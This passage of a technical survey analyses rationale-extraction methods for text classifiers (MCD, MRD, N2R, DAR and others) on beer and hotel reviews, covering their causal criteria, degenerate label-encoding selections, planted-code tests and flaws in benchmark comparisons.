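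The other half starts from a rationale that contains all the direct causes. If a path from an unselected variable reaches the label through an arrow from a direct cause, the selected cause blocks it. Any other path must reach the label through an arrow that leads out of the label. The theorem excludes such arrows by assuming that the label has no effect on anything in the text.

Liu and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that annotators usually label a finished text and don't edit it afterwards. They also name exceptions, such as images that someone colours according to their labels. The film reviews with planted punctuation are another, because the label influenced which mark the researchers inserted. Beer reviews are a doubtful case because the same person writes the text and gives the ratings, and may choose a rating first and then write a closing verdict to match.

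The proof also assumes that no hidden variable directly influences both the text and the label. In the beer data, the reviewer's experience of the beer probably influences both. The path text ← experience → label then stays open whichever passages the selector picks, because the experience isn't a passage. A short rationale can then come close to the ideal but may never reach it.

Finally, the theorem sets a minimum for the rationale but no maximum. The whole review always meets the condition, and so does the smell passage together with the taste passage. As in RNP, only the sparsity penalty keeps the rationale short.

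### Two objectives and a shared predictor

The true probabilities are unknown, so MCD uses one predictor, f_p, to estimate both of them. Training alternates between two objectives:

predictor: minimize H_c(Y, f_p(Z)) + H_c(Y, f_p(X))

selector: minimize D_KL( f_p(X) ‖ f_p(Z) ) + Ω(M)

In the predictor's step, f_p learns to predict the label from the rationale and, separately, from the full text. The gradient stops at the rationale, so neither prediction loss changes the selector. In the selector's step, the predictor's weights stay fixed, and the selector learns to pick words for which f_p gives the same output as it does for the full text. The true label therefore affects the selector only through what f_p has learned. For a new text, the model only needs to run the selector and then the predictor on the rationale, as in RNP.

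### Why exact MCD ranks rationales as MMI does

Liu and colleagues present MCD as an alternative to the MMI criterion, but with exact probabilities the two criteria always prefer the same rationale. For a single review, the divergence is the average of log P(Y | X) − log P(Y | Z) over labels drawn from P(Y | X). Averaging over all reviews as well gives

average D_KL( P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | Z) ) = average of log P(Y | X) − average of log P(Y | Z)

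= H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X)

The last step uses the definition of conditional entropy as the average negative log of the conditional probability. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains after reading the whole text, and no selector can change it. Minimizing the divergence therefore means minimizing H(Y | Z), as the MMI criterion does. With the same length limit, MCD and MMI rank all rationales in the same order, and the difference in nats between any two rationales is the same under both criteria.

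In the beer brand example, H(Y | X) is 0.33 nats. Uninformative words have a divergence of 0.37 nats (0.69 − 0.33, calculated before rounding), the taste passage has 0.23, and the smell passage has 0. A selector that moves from uninformative words to the taste passage lowers its loss by 0.14 nats, exactly as under MMI, and the taste passage is still a local optimum.

The derivation doesn't depend on how the selector works, so it also applies to selectors that pick different words in each review. If MCD finds better rationales than RNP, the improvement must come from how its networks approximate the probabilities and how they are trained.

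### Where MCD's gains can come from

One difference is the selector's target. The divergence between the two outputs of f_p equals a cross-entropy minus an entropy:

D_KL( f_p(X) ‖ f_p(Z) ) = H_c( f_p(X), f_p(Z) ) − H( f_p(X) )

The selector can't influence the second term, because f_p(X) doesn't depend on the rationale. The selector therefore minimizes RNP's cross-entropy loss with the full-text prediction in place of the true label. Huang and colleagues used the same kind of loss for output matching in DMR, but only to train the predictor, whereas MCD uses it to train the selector.

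If the full-text prediction f_p(X) is accurate, using it as the target has the same effect on average as using the label, but it is less noisy. In the example, a tenth of the reviews with a favourable smell passage have a negative label. RNP trains its selector to find words in those reviews that predict "negative", which may be complaints about the taste. MCD's target for the same reviews is 90% positive. This advantage disappears if f_p has memorized the labels of the training reviews.

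The predictor f_p also trains on full reviews, which RNP's predictor never receives. At the start, f_p outputs about 50% for every input, so the divergence is close to zero whatever the selector picks. The selector therefore receives little training signal until f_p has learned something from rationales or full reviews. This delay may prevent an early, accidental preference for one passage from becoming fixed, which can happen in RNP.

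The published results fit an explanation based on training. Liu and colleagues replaced the Kullback-Leibler divergence with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, whose average doesn't reduce to H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X). Rationale F1 changed by up to 6.6 points but rose about as often as it fell, and both versions beat the same baselines. With pretrained BERT as the encoder, MCD reached an F1 of 87.1 on decorrelated appearance reviews, where RNP had 14.7. Spurious correlations are weaker in those reviews, so handling them better is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Liu and colleagues also warn that results with pretrained models are very sensitive to tuning. Their comparisons don't include an RNP model whose predictor also trains on full texts, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from that change alone.

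Full-text training can teach the selector to prefer a shortcut when the full text contains one. In Chang and colleagues' three-variable example, suppose that f_p relies only on the overall verdict when it reads a whole review, but has learned to use whichever passage it receives as a rationale. The verdict then has a divergence of zero. The smell passage, which is the cause, has a divergence of 0.32 nats, because it disagrees with the verdict in 18% of reviews, and in those reviews f_p gives opposite answers for the two passages. The selector learns to prefer the verdict because its divergence is lower.

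### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem treats the rationale as a fixed set of variables, the same passages in every review. A selector that reads the text first can choose differently each time, and then the theorem no longer applies. If the selector uses a hyphen as a code for the smell passage, the rationale reveals whether that passage is favourable, so

H(Y | Z) = H(Y | smell passage) = 0.33 nats = H(Y | X)

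The divergence is zero. By MCD's criterion, a lone hyphen is as good as the smell passage.

Liu and colleagues argue that d-separation also covers this case. They draw the selected hyphen as an effect of the smell passage, which gives the path hyphen ← smell → label, and note that conditioning on the smell passage blocks this path. This is correct, but it shows only that the hyphen adds no information about the label once the rationale includes the smell passage, not that the rationale has to include it.

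D-separation guarantees independence, but variables can also be independent without being d-separated, which leaves a gap in the argument. If the rationale is the hyphen code, the arrow from smell to label remains open in the graph. The unselected smell passage is still independent of the label given the code, because the code already determines whether the passage is favourable. The divergence measures only independence, so it can't detect the open arrow. The same thing happens without a code when a review has two passages on smell that always agree. Selecting one brings the divergence to zero, even if both are direct causes.

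In the later work on A2I, Liu and colleagues similarly conclude that a causal method can't deal with correlations that the selector adds if it considers only the causal relationships in the original dataset.

MCD's training may still protect against codes that its criterion doesn't rule out. When Liu and colleagues planted a code in the selector before training, RNP's rationale F1 fell as low as 8.8, while MCD's stayed between 61 and 63. MCD's predictor trains on full reviews, in which the first word is present for both classes, so it should be less likely to learn that word as a signal. It could still learn to respond to the word only in short inputs, so the protection isn't guaranteed.

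Features that the label causes pose a separate problem for MCD. In the three-variable example, the label influences the overall verdict X₂, which violates the theorem's assumption. Nothing can block the direct path from the label to X₂, so X₂ must be in the rationale for the remaining features to be d-separated from the label. If the rationale can hold two passages, MCD selects the smell passage and the verdict, which together have a divergence of zero. If it can hold only one, the smell passage, the verdict and the palate passage each have a divergence of 0.15 nats, so the criterion doesn't favor the cause. Liu and colleagues correctly note that d-separation still ensures that all direct causes are in the rationale when the assumption fails, but the reader can't tell which of the selected passages they are.

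### MRD: judging a rationale by what remains

In 2024, Liu and colleagues reversed the approach. Instead of asking how well the rationale predicts the label, they ask how much worse the prediction becomes without it. Removing uninformative words from a beer review doesn't change the probability of a positive smell label. Removing the taste passage doesn't change it either, because the smell passage is still there. Only removing the smell passage does. Their criterion, maximum remaining discrepancy or MRD, is

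maximize over Z: average of D_KL( P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | X₋Z) )

By the same derivation as before, this average equals H(Y | X₋Z) − H(Y | X), which is the information about the label lost by deleting the rationale from the text. The table compares the three criteria, in nats, for the beer brand example. Higher values are better for MMI and MRD, and lower values are better for MCD.

| Text selected | MMI | MCD | MRD |
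|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative words | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Taste passage | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Smell passage | 0.37 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Smell and taste passages | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Hyphen code for the smell passage | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between smell and taste is 0.23 nats in every column, so MRD doesn't separate the cause from the spurious text more clearly than MMI does. The two criteria differ in how they score uninformative words, which are 0.14 nats below the taste passage under MMI but level with it under MRD.

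This may make training easier in two ways. First, if the selector starts on uninformative words, moving to the taste passage doesn't improve its objective, so only moves towards the smell passage do. Second, if the selector has already settled on taste, dropping part of that passage doesn't worsen the objective, whereas under MMI the selector might have to pass through selections that predict worse. Liu and colleagues summarize the aim as making data full of spurious features as easy to work with as clean data. Penalty methods such as INVRAT could in principle do the same, but only with a penalty weight that exactly cancels the 0.14 nats.

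MRD also does not reward codes. If the selector uses the hyphen code, the smell passage remains in the unselected text, and the label is as predictable from that text as before. The selector gains nothing by signaling the class to the predictor, because MRD rewards it for making this prediction fail.

### How MRD trains, and what its predictor never receives

MRD's training looks like MCD's, with the remaining text in place of the rationale:

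predictor: minimize H_c(Y, f_p(X)) + H_c(Y, f_p(X₋Z))

selector: minimize −D_KL( f_p(X) ‖ f_p(X₋Z) ) + Ω(M)

One predictor again estimates both distributions, though Liu and colleagues report that two separate networks sometimes work better. Because a rationale is only 10% to 30% of a review, the remaining text still resembles a full review. This avoids a weakness of DAR, which requires a predictor to classify short, unfamiliar fragments.

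However, neither objective trains f_p on the rationale. RNP's guarantee that unselected words can't contribute to the prediction holds only for a predictor that receives the rationale alone. A user who wants that guarantee would have to train such a predictor on the selector's rationales. The published results for MRD include rationale F1 but not the accuracy of predictions from the rationales, so they don't show how accurate this predictor would be.

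The selector can also raise its score by exploiting errors in f_p. With exact probabilities, no selection in the beer brand example can score more than 0.37 nats. But if f_p gives a full review a 99% probability of being positive and the remaining text a probability of 1%, the divergence for that review is 4.5 nats. Deletions that leave f_p confidently wrong can therefore score highly, whether or not the deleted words are the reason for the label. Training f_p on the remaining text counteracts this, but only as fast as f_p learns.

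The complement predictor in Yu, Chang and colleagues' three-player model also uses the unselected words, but only to supplement RNP's prediction loss. MRD is new in basing the selector's criterion on the remaining text alone and in using that criterion to find causes.

### When removing the cause changes little

MRD treats taste as noise only while the smell passage is still in the remaining text. Once the selector has picked smell, the causal passage, taste becomes the best remaining clue to the label, even though it is spurious. Adding taste then raises MRD's value from 0.23 to 0.37 nats (see the table). This gain of 0.14 nats equals the value MMI gives to taste alone, before the selector has found smell. If the length limit leaves room for both passages, MRD selects both.

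MRD's lead over MCD on beer reviews is in line with this. It is as high as 10.4 points of F1 at 10% sparsity but less than one point at 30%, where the limit allows more text than the marked passages contain. In the hotel results, however, the leads are larger at 30% than at 10%.

Redundant causes are a bigger problem. Suppose a reviewer describes the smell in the first sentence and repeats the same opinion in the last. Deleting either sentence alone changes nothing because the other remains, so each has an MRD value of zero. If the length limit allows only one of them, MRD does not favor either over uninformative words, which also have a value of zero. Liu and colleagues avoid this case in their analysis by assuming that the selector picks either all of the causal text or none of it.

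The information in real passages usually overlaps only in part. Consider two passages that each match the label 90% of the time, with independent errors. Under MMI, the first passage selected adds 0.37 nats and the second adds 0.15. MRD reverses these values, so its signal is weakest at the beginning, when the selector has found little of the cause. The same applies to single words. Deleting "great" from "smells great, a wonderful aroma" hardly affects the prediction, so the selector may have to pick most of the phrase before MRD rewards it.

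MRD's signal also weakens as the spurious correlation gets stronger, because the spurious text becomes a better substitute for the cause. If both passages in the beer brand example agreed with the brand's reputation 99% of the time instead of 90%, the taste passage would predict the smell passage almost perfectly, and MRD's reward for selecting smell would fall from 0.23 to 0.03 nats. MMI's margin between smell and taste would also be 0.03 nats. But under MMI, smell would still score far above uninformative words, while under MRD it would score barely above them.

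MRD also does not distinguish features that the label causes from features that cause the label. In the three-variable example, it gives the palate passage X₃ a value of zero, because X₃ adds nothing once the other two are known. This is an improvement on MMI, which rates all three equally. But MRD gives the same value, 0.09 nats, to the smell passage, which is a cause of the label, and the overall verdict, which is an effect. Given the label, these two are equally accurate and independent of each other, so swapping them does not change the calculation.

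### Scoring how strongly the network uses an input

*Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) proposes a criterion that involves no information about the label. It starts from the problem that MMI gives diminishing returns for completing a rationale.

To measure the effect, the researchers took human-marked rationales from beer and hotel reviews, replaced some of the words with random words from elsewhere in the same review, and gave the result to a trained RNP predictor. On aroma reviews, once more than about 60% of the words were genuine, each additional genuine word lowered the cross-entropy by less. By contrast, the norm of the predictor's internal representation (the length of the vector that the encoder computes just before the output layer) grew faster as the share of genuine words rose.

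The resulting method, N2R (norm to rationale), trains the two networks on different objectives:

selector: minimize −log ‖Enc(Z)‖ + Ω(M)

predictor: minimize H_c(Y, f_p(Z))

Enc(Z) is the encoder's representation of the rationale. The selector learns to choose text that gives this representation a large norm, while the predictor learns to predict the label as usual. The encoder's weights stay fixed when the selector updates, so the encoder can't increase the norm by scaling up its output.

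The explanation comes from research on detecting unfamiliar inputs. A trained network's weight matrix tends to have low rank, which means that it responds to only some of the directions an input vector can take. A small example uses one layer with this matrix:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

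The input (1, 0, 0, 0) gives the output (1, 1, 1), whose norm is √3, or about 1.73. The input (0, 0, 0, 1) gives zero, because the layer has learned nothing about the fourth direction.

For such a layer, the paper derives a norm proportional to the share of useful content, so the gains do not diminish as that share rises. Raising it from 60% to 80%, for example, would increase the norm by a third. The derivation assumes that every useful dimension contributes equally and that noise contributes nothing. To support the assumption about noise, the paper cites a theorem that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. But the irrelevant words in a beer review are ordinary words that also occur in relevant passages, not random vectors. The paper acknowledges that useful dimensions may not contribute equally and relies on the measured curves to confirm the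 general trend.

A large norm shows that the network responds to a piece of text, not that the text is a reason for the label. The encoder trains only on what the selector picks. If the selector starts with the taste passage, the encoder learns to respond to words about taste, those words then produce a large norm, and the selector keeps choosing them. The selector's objective wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it contains neither the label nor a prediction from the full text. For the same reason, the selector gains nothing directly from signalling the class. If a hyphen raises the norm, it probably does so in both positive and negative reviews, and picking hyphens in both doesn't signal the class.

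The evidence on spurious selection is limited. The numbers of beer reviews match those in the decorrelated subsets, so a test on distinguishing waterbirds from landbirds in photographs is more relevant. In a published example, RNP selected much of the water and only a small part of the bird, while N2R selected the whole bird. Across the test photographs, F1 against the birds' outlines rose from 35.0 with RNP to 49.1 with N2R. The background is an obvious shortcut, but the paper doesn't report separately how often each method selected it.

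The paper also tests a version that adds the norm to RNP's prediction loss (the MMI criterion) instead of replacing that loss. The prediction loss is expected to give the stronger signal early in training, when the selector has found few relevant words, and the norm is expected to give the stronger signal later. On all four text datasets, this version had a higher rationale F1 than N2R alone, by 0.6 to 2.6 points.

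## How well the methods remove spurious and degenerate selections

Nearly all of these methods beat RNP in the papers that introduced them, but each paper has its own data, tuning and baselines. Four papers led by Wei Liu, on MCD, MRD, DAR and A2I, compare many of the methods. Their tables mix their own measurements with scores copied from earlier papers, and the source of a score sometimes affects it more than the choice of method does. The four papers also share several authors and much of their set-up, so agreement between them isn't independent replication.

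### Correlated beer reviews

The MCD tests use correlated BeerAdvocate, where spurious selection should be the main risk. Liu and colleagues copied the scores for RNP, INVRAT and Inter-RAT from Yue and colleagues and averaged MCD's scores over five runs. They don't mark FR's scores as copied, so they presumably ran FR themselves. The table gives rationale F1 at about 10% sparsity, with precision in brackets.

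| Aspect | RNP | INVRAT | Inter-RAT | FR | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 23.6 (32.4) | 36.2 (42.6) | 54.6 (66.0) | 52.6 (70.4) | 63.9 (94.2) |
| Aroma | 37.6 (44.8) | 40.1 (41.2) | 51.1 (55.4) | 52.1 (68.1) | 65.8 (84.6) |
| Palate | 24.0 (24.6) | 39.5 (34.9) | 40.2 (34.6) | 42.3 (43.7) | 53.1 (60.9) |

FR, a 2022 method, aims to prevent degenerate selection by having the selector and predictor share an encoder. The encoder must process full texts for the selector and rationales for the predictor, which is meant to stop the predictor from treating an uninformative token, such as a hyphen, as a signal for a particular label.

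MCD has the highest F1 on every aspect, and it keeps its lead at 20% and 30% sparsity. More surprisingly, FR beats INVRAT in all nine combinations of aspect and sparsity and Inter-RAT in eight of them, although it wasn't designed to remove spurious correlations. Perhaps RNP also makes degenerate selections on the correlated data, and FR helps by reducing them. Alternatively, the copied scores may be too low.

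There are signs of the second. INVRAT scores below RNP on aroma at 20% sparsity (37.5 against 43.5) and at 30% (33.8 against 36.4), although its penalty should help most on correlated data. One reason may be that the original division into environments is missing. RNP's copied scores also look odd. When it can select 30% of the text instead of 20%, its recall on appearance falls from 44.9% to 41.2%, so the longer rationales contain less of the marked text. At 30% on palate, 15.4% of the words it selects are in marked passages, hardly more than the 12.4% that random selection would give.

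### Copied baselines and new runs

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested MRD on the same beer data and the three hotel aspects. They again copied the beer scores of INVRAT and Inter-RAT, and MCD's beer scores match those in the earlier paper. RNP's scores differ from that paper's and come with standard deviations over five runs, so they are apparently new. The comparison also includes NIR, which adds noise to the selected rationales during training. Each cell gives rationale F1 at about 10%, 20% and 30% sparsity.

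| Aspect | RNP | Inter-RAT | NIR | MCD | MRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 60.0 / 73.5 / 70.3 | 54.6 / 68.6 / 60.8 | 59.2 / 77.6 / 73.3 | 63.9 / 82.3 / 73.4 | 65.7 / 84.1 / 73.5 |
| Beer, aroma | 43.5 / 67.7 / 53.9 | 51.1 / 52.8 / 49.6 | 57.2 / 70.4 / 56.8 | 65.8 / 72.8 / 60.4 | 68.1 / 73.6 / 61.2 |
| Beer, palate | 52.4 / 47.0 / 34.0 | 40.2 / 36.4 / 32.8 | 23.1 / 42.0 / 24.5 | 53.1 / 50.5 / 42.9 | 63.5 / 54.1 / 43.0 |
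| Hotel, location | 51.4 / 47.0 / 28.2 | 36.4 / 32.9 / 28.1 | 50.8 / 46.3 / 19.2 | 52.7 / 47.3 / 34.8 | 54.4 / 48.6 / 39.5 |
| Hotel, service | 43.1 / 40.4 / 21.1 | 32.4 / 31.7 / 28.7 | 43.3 / 42.5 / 27.9 | 44.7 / 41.4 / 32.5 | 46.3 / 44.0 / 35.8 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 35.6 / 30.1 / 23.2 | 33.4 / 31.3 / 26.4 | 37.6 / 30.3 / 25.4 | 35.9 / 30.8 / 25.5 | 36.6 / 31.7 / 28.9 |

In the new comparison, RNP's F1 on beer appearance at 10% sparsity rises from 23.6 to 60.0. Its average over the nine beer settings rises from 32.0 to 55.8, which cuts MCD's average lead over RNP from 31 points to 7. The gap also shrinks on hotel service. The MCD paper reported 47.8 for MCD and 33.5 for RNP, with the RNP score copied from the FR paper. In the new comparison, at slightly lower sparsity, MCD scores 44.7 and RNP 43.1.

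Plain RNP's scores in the new runs are also higher than INVRAT's in all nine beer settings and higher than Inter-RAT's in eight. This isn't a fair comparison, because the INVRAT and Inter-RAT scores are still the copied ones, and careful tuning might improve those methods as much as it improved RNP. But the beer results no longer show that either method selects better text than a well-tuned RNP model. On the hotel data, where there were apparently no published Inter-RAT scores to copy, Inter-RAT scores lower than RNP in six of nine settings. In the A2I tests on decorrelated beer reviews, Liu and colleagues also report a lower F1 for Inter-RAT than for RNP in seven of nine settings, from a single run each.

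MRD beats MCD in all 18 settings, by 2.3 points on average. A quarter of the total gain comes from one setting, palate at 10% sparsity. NIR scores one point higher than MRD on hotel cleanliness at 10% sparsity (37.6 against 36.6), although the published table marks MRD as the best method in every setting.

MCD and MRD outperform RNP partly because they avoid failed runs. On aroma at 10% sparsity, RNP's F1 averages 43.5 with a standard deviation of 21.7, which is what four runs at about 54 and one near zero would give. RNP's deviations are also large on hotel location (13.7) and service (11.9) at 30% sparsity, whereas the deviation never exceeds 2.9 for MCD or 3.7 for MRD. On the hotel reviews, MRD beats RNP by an average of only 2.3 points at 10% and 20% sparsity, but by 10.6 at 30%, where RNP is least stable. For someone who trains a model once and has no annotated rationales to check it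 with, this stability may matter more than a few points of average F1.

### Do the natural correlations mislead RNP?

The new scores also remove most of the evidence that the correlations between beer ratings do much harm. With about a fifth of the text selected, the new runs on the correlated data score 73.5 for appearance. The older scores were 42.0 on the correlated data and 72.3 on the decorrelated data, which suggested a loss of about 30 points. Averaged over three aspects and three sparsity levels, RNP's F1 is 55.8 on the correlated data in the MRD tests and 56.8 on the decorrelated data in the A2I tests.

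RNP's similar scores on the correlated and decorrelated versions may be partly a coincidence. The decorrelated scores come from one run per setting, and for aroma and palate the correlated training sets contain about twice as many reviews, which could offset some of the harm from the correlations. Even so, if spurious selection were the main reason for RNP's poor rationales, its scores should differ clearly between the two versions. They don't, which suggests that MCD and MRD improve on RNP mainly in other ways, for instance by training their predictors on full or nearly full texts. The published comparisons don't include results for MCD and MRD on both versions at the same sparsity levels, so they can't confirm this explanation or rule it out.

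### DAR on beer and hotel reviews

Liu and colleagues tested DAR on the decorrelated beer reviews and the hotel reviews, selecting about as much text as human annotators had marked. They reran Inter-RAT on both datasets and DMR on the beer reviews, but used previously reported scores for RNP on both datasets and for DMR on the hotel reviews. For A2R on the beer reviews, they give both the score from their own run and the published one.

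| Aspect | RNP | DMR | Inter-RAT | A2R, rerun | A2R, published | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 72.8 | 70.7 | 57.3 | 72.5 | 72.9 | 79.8 |
| Beer, aroma | 65.9 | 59.3 | 64.0 | 63.2 | 70.0 | 74.4 |
| Beer, palate | 51.0 | 52.0 | 50.5 | 57.4 | 58.0 | 66.6 |
| Hotel, location | 48.6 | 53.1 | 39.1 | 43.1 | – | 56.0 |
| Hotel, service | 39.1 | 43.3 | 37.2 | 37.2 | – | 48.4 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 33.0 | 33.7 | 34.9 | 33.3 | – | 39.5 |

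DAR leads in every row. Inter-RAT again does worse than RNP on most aspects, including hotel location (39.1 against 48.6). The hotel ratings are less correlated than the beer ratings, so Inter-RAT's adjustment has less confounding to remove, but that wouldn't explain a loss of nine points. The comparison leaves out FR, which is a serious gap because FR was designed to address the same fault and did well in the other tests.

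The published A2R and RNP scores on beer also seem to use a different definition of F1. A2R's precision on aroma is 79.3% and its recall is 71.3%, which have a harmonic mean of 75.1, but its reported F1 is 70.0. A2R probably calculated F1 for each review and then averaged, whereas DAR's scores match an F1 calculated from average precision and average recall. The first method can never give a higher score than the second. For example, if one rationale has 100% precision and 50% recall and another has the reverse, each has an F1 of 66.7, so the first method gives 66.7. Average precision and average recall are both 75%, so the second method gives 75.

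A2R's published results would be 77.4 on appearance, 75.1 on aroma and 62.5 on palate if they were calculated in the same way as DAR's. DAR's lead on palate, which the DAR paper presents as its largest improvement on the beer data, would then shrink from 8.6 points to about 4, and A2R would move slightly ahead on aroma. A2R also selected one whole sentence per review, which Liu and colleagues call easier than choosing individual words. When they ran A2R themselves, it chose words and scored lower on aroma, so both the scoring method and the unit of selection affect the result.

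### Starting from a planted code

Benchmarks on natural reviews don't show which fault a method has corrected, so to study degenerate selection, researchers create the fault deliberately and test whether training can undo it. In the skewed-selector test, which RNP failed, they first train the selector to signal the class through the opening token. They stop this pre-training once the token identifies the class with an accuracy above a threshold, so a higher threshold means a stronger signal. Liu and colleagues ran MCD on decorrelated palate reviews and copied the other scores from the FR paper. The table gives rationale F1, with label accuracy in brackets.

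| Threshold | RNP | FR | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 42.7 (83.9) | 63.4 (81.5) | 62.6 (84.6) |
| 70% | 10.8 (84.1) | 58.1 (88.3) | 61.4 (81.1) |
| 75% | 8.8 (87.6) | 51.0 (84.8) | 63.1 (84.2) |

FR resists the code much better than RNP but loses about 12 points as it gets stronger, while MCD's F1 hardly changes.

In the same test, Liu and colleagues report an F1 of 53.6 for DAR at the 65% threshold, 51.2 at 70% and 49.7 at 75%. DAR is therefore far more robust than RNP, but it does not fully recover from the planted code, since it scored 66.6 on palate from a normal start.

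A good F1 in this test doesn't prove that the code is gone. The models select about 13% of the text, or roughly 17 tokens of an average annotated review. A selector could find the right passage and still add the opening token for one class, which would lower precision by only about six points. Counting how often the selector picks the opening token in each class would show whether the signal survives, but the published tables don't include these counts. The code is also crude. A selector that first predicts the label and then picks words to match it, as in the example from Zheng and colleagues, would be much harder to detect.

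In the skewed-predictor test, which comes from the A2R paper, researchers train the predictor on only the first sentence of each review for 10, 15 or 20 rounds, then train the predictor and selector normally. The first sentence of a beer review is usually about appearance, so the predictor learns to rely on text irrelevant to aroma and palate, and its feedback then trains the selector to choose such text. The table gives F1 scores for RNP, A2R and DAR, with the RNP and A2R scores copied from the A2R paper.

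| Rounds on first sentences | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61.5 / 69.2 / 73.9 | 5.5 / 45.5 / 60.0 |
| 15 | 49.3 / 51.7 / 74.2 | 1.3 / 27.7 / 60.1 |
| 20 | 11.0 / 46.3 / 74.2 | 0.6 / 0.6 / 59.8 |

DAR's scores are almost the same after 20 rounds as after 10. Its selector also learns from the frozen full-text predictor, which skips the harmful pre-training and so keeps guiding the selector towards relevant sentences. The papers calculate F1 differently, but this matters only in the easiest case, aroma after 10 rounds, where A2R would score 74.3. In the harder cases, DAR's lead is far too large to be explained by the difference in calculation.

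Both tests show whether a method can recover from a bad start, but not how often ordinary training produces one. Liu and colleagues call the review in which RNP selected only a hyphen "cherry-picked". The failed RNP runs in the MRD comparison are better evidence that severe failures happen without interference, although an average and a standard deviation don't show what the selector chose in those runs.

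### From small encoders to pretrained ones

Most of these results come from gated recurrent units (GRUs), small networks that process a text word by word. The researchers train them from scratch on top of ready-made word vectors. RNP and FR chose worse rationales when they used a pretrained language model instead. The next table, from the MCD paper, gives rationale F1 on decorrelated appearance reviews. Liu and colleagues copied the scores for RNP and FR from the FR paper.

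| Model | GRU | ELECTRA-small | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 72.3 | 13.7 | 14.7 |
| FR | 82.8 | 14.6 | 29.8 |
| MCD | 80.1 | 85.2 | 87.1 |

FR scored slightly higher than MCD with GRUs, but switching to BERT lowered FR's score by 53 points and raised MCD's by 7. With ELECTRA, MCD also did far better than FR on the other two aspects, scoring 82.3 against 56.7 on aroma and 61.6 against 11.3 on palate.

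Liu and colleagues found a similar contrast with DAR. Using BERT on the same aspect, DAR scored 72.8 and RNP, which they ran themselves, scored 20.5. Random selection of the same amount of text would score about 17, so RNP's rationales were barely better than chance, yet it classified 92.1% of the reviews correctly, more than DAR's 89.9%. They suggest that a powerful pretrained predictor can recognize very small deviations in the selected text, which would make a code easier to establish. The MCD paper instead suggests overfitting, which is worse in larger models when the data contain spurious correlations. Both explanations are plausible, but neither paper tests them, and the DAR paper states that the cause is still unknown.

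Pretrained encoders don't help every method that trains on full texts. DAR scored 72.8 with BERT, below the 79.8 it reached with GRUs. In separate tests on appearance at 10% sparsity, Liu and colleagues report that MRD had an F1 of 54.6 with BERT (standard deviation 8.8) and 65.7 with GRUs (standard deviation 1.1). RNP doesn't always collapse with BERT, which improved its rationales in Yue and colleagues' test on film reviews.

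Tuning may explain some of this variation. Zhang and colleagues found that very small changes in the settings can cause large differences in results when the encoder is pretrained. The MCD paper therefore recommends testing claims on small models until the reason is found. For MRD, Liu and colleagues lacked the computing power to tune the baselines with BERT, so they copied those scores from Zhang and colleagues. The copied scores appear to be averages over reviews. If they are, MRD's lead over the best baseline falls from 15.6 to 13.3 points on appearance and from 6.0 to 3.2 on aroma, where MRD's standard deviation is 4.5.

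These encoder tests are from 2022 to 2025, and BERT is from 2018. They show that a method that works with a small encoder can fail with a larger one, but they don't show how it would behave with a current large language model as selector and predictor.

### What rationale F1 can show about shortcuts

At low sparsity, precision is a better guide to spurious selection than F1. MCD's precision on appearance at 10% sparsity is 94.2%, so at most 6% of the words it selects can come from passages on taste or smell. Its F1 is only 63.9, but the length limit caps F1 at 68 even for a perfect selection. On palate, 39% of MCD's selected words are outside the marked passages. These could be praise for the taste, which would be a shortcut, or harmless neutral words next to the right passage.

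At 30% sparsity, a model must select 30% of a review in which people marked only 12.4%, so more than half of its rationale has to be other text. Low precision is unavoidable, and a method that fills the extra space with the passage about taste gets the same score as one that fills it with full stops.

Annotators marked several aspects of the beer reviews, so researchers could count how many of the selected words belong to the wrong aspect. The published tables don't include this count, only individual reviews. In an aroma review where RNP selected only text about palate, Inter-RAT and FR selected text about aroma together with "felt very smooth", and MCD selected only text about aroma. In an appearance review from the MRD paper, MCD included "aroma is fruity", while MRD selected only text about appearance. These examples show methods selecting text about the wrong aspect, but the researchers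 who proposed the winning method chose them. With planted shortcuts, such as the punctuation marks in film and beer reviews, researchers can count spurious selections directly over the whole test set, but the shortcuts are artificial.

Rationale F1 also can't detect a code made of relevant words. The hotel test sets don't have the beer data's shortage of negative reviews, but they contain only about 200 reviews each, so small differences on them are uncertain.

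### Choosing models with the help of the test set

The choice of stopping point and training settings can affect a comparison as much as the training objective. In the DAR experiments, Liu and colleagues stopped each rerun baseline at its best F1 on the annotated test set, but stopped DAR at its best accuracy on the development set, to compensate for possibly imperfect tuning of the baselines. This gives the baselines an advantage, so DAR's lead over the rerun methods is, if anything, understated. It also makes the baseline scores higher than a user could expect, because a user has no annotated rationales for choosing when to stop.

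Tuning by hand can introduce a bias in the other direction. If settings are equally good and scores vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten results will on average be about 3 points above a typical one. If researchers choose that result by its test score, the gain is entirely due to chance, and it is larger than MRD's average lead over MCD. A fixed random seed doesn't remove the problem. Liu and colleagues tuned the rerun baselines under one seed and noticed that the best settings for DMR varied a lot from seed to seed. Averages over five seeds, as in the MCD and MRD experiments, are more reliable, provided the researchers didn't use the same seeds to choose the settings.

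Accuracy on the development set is the usual alternative because it needs no marked rationales. However, it rewards codes, and on the correlated beer data it also favours models that lean towards "positive". Of the 29,806 development reviews for appearance, 28,488 are positive, so a model that always predicted "positive" would be right 95.6% of the time. Liu and colleagues report accuracies between 75.8% and 86.7% for FR and MCD on appearance. Both models were trained on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so the class balance gave them no bias towards either class. Stopping at the highest development accuracy favours checkpoints that happen to lean towards "positive", and these needn't have the best rationales. Averaging the accuracies for the two classes would avoid this. Testing the predictor on full texts, as in the hotel experiment that led to DAR, would be a useful additional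 check, though it can't detect a shortcut that full texts also contain.

### Robustness and comparison with a language model

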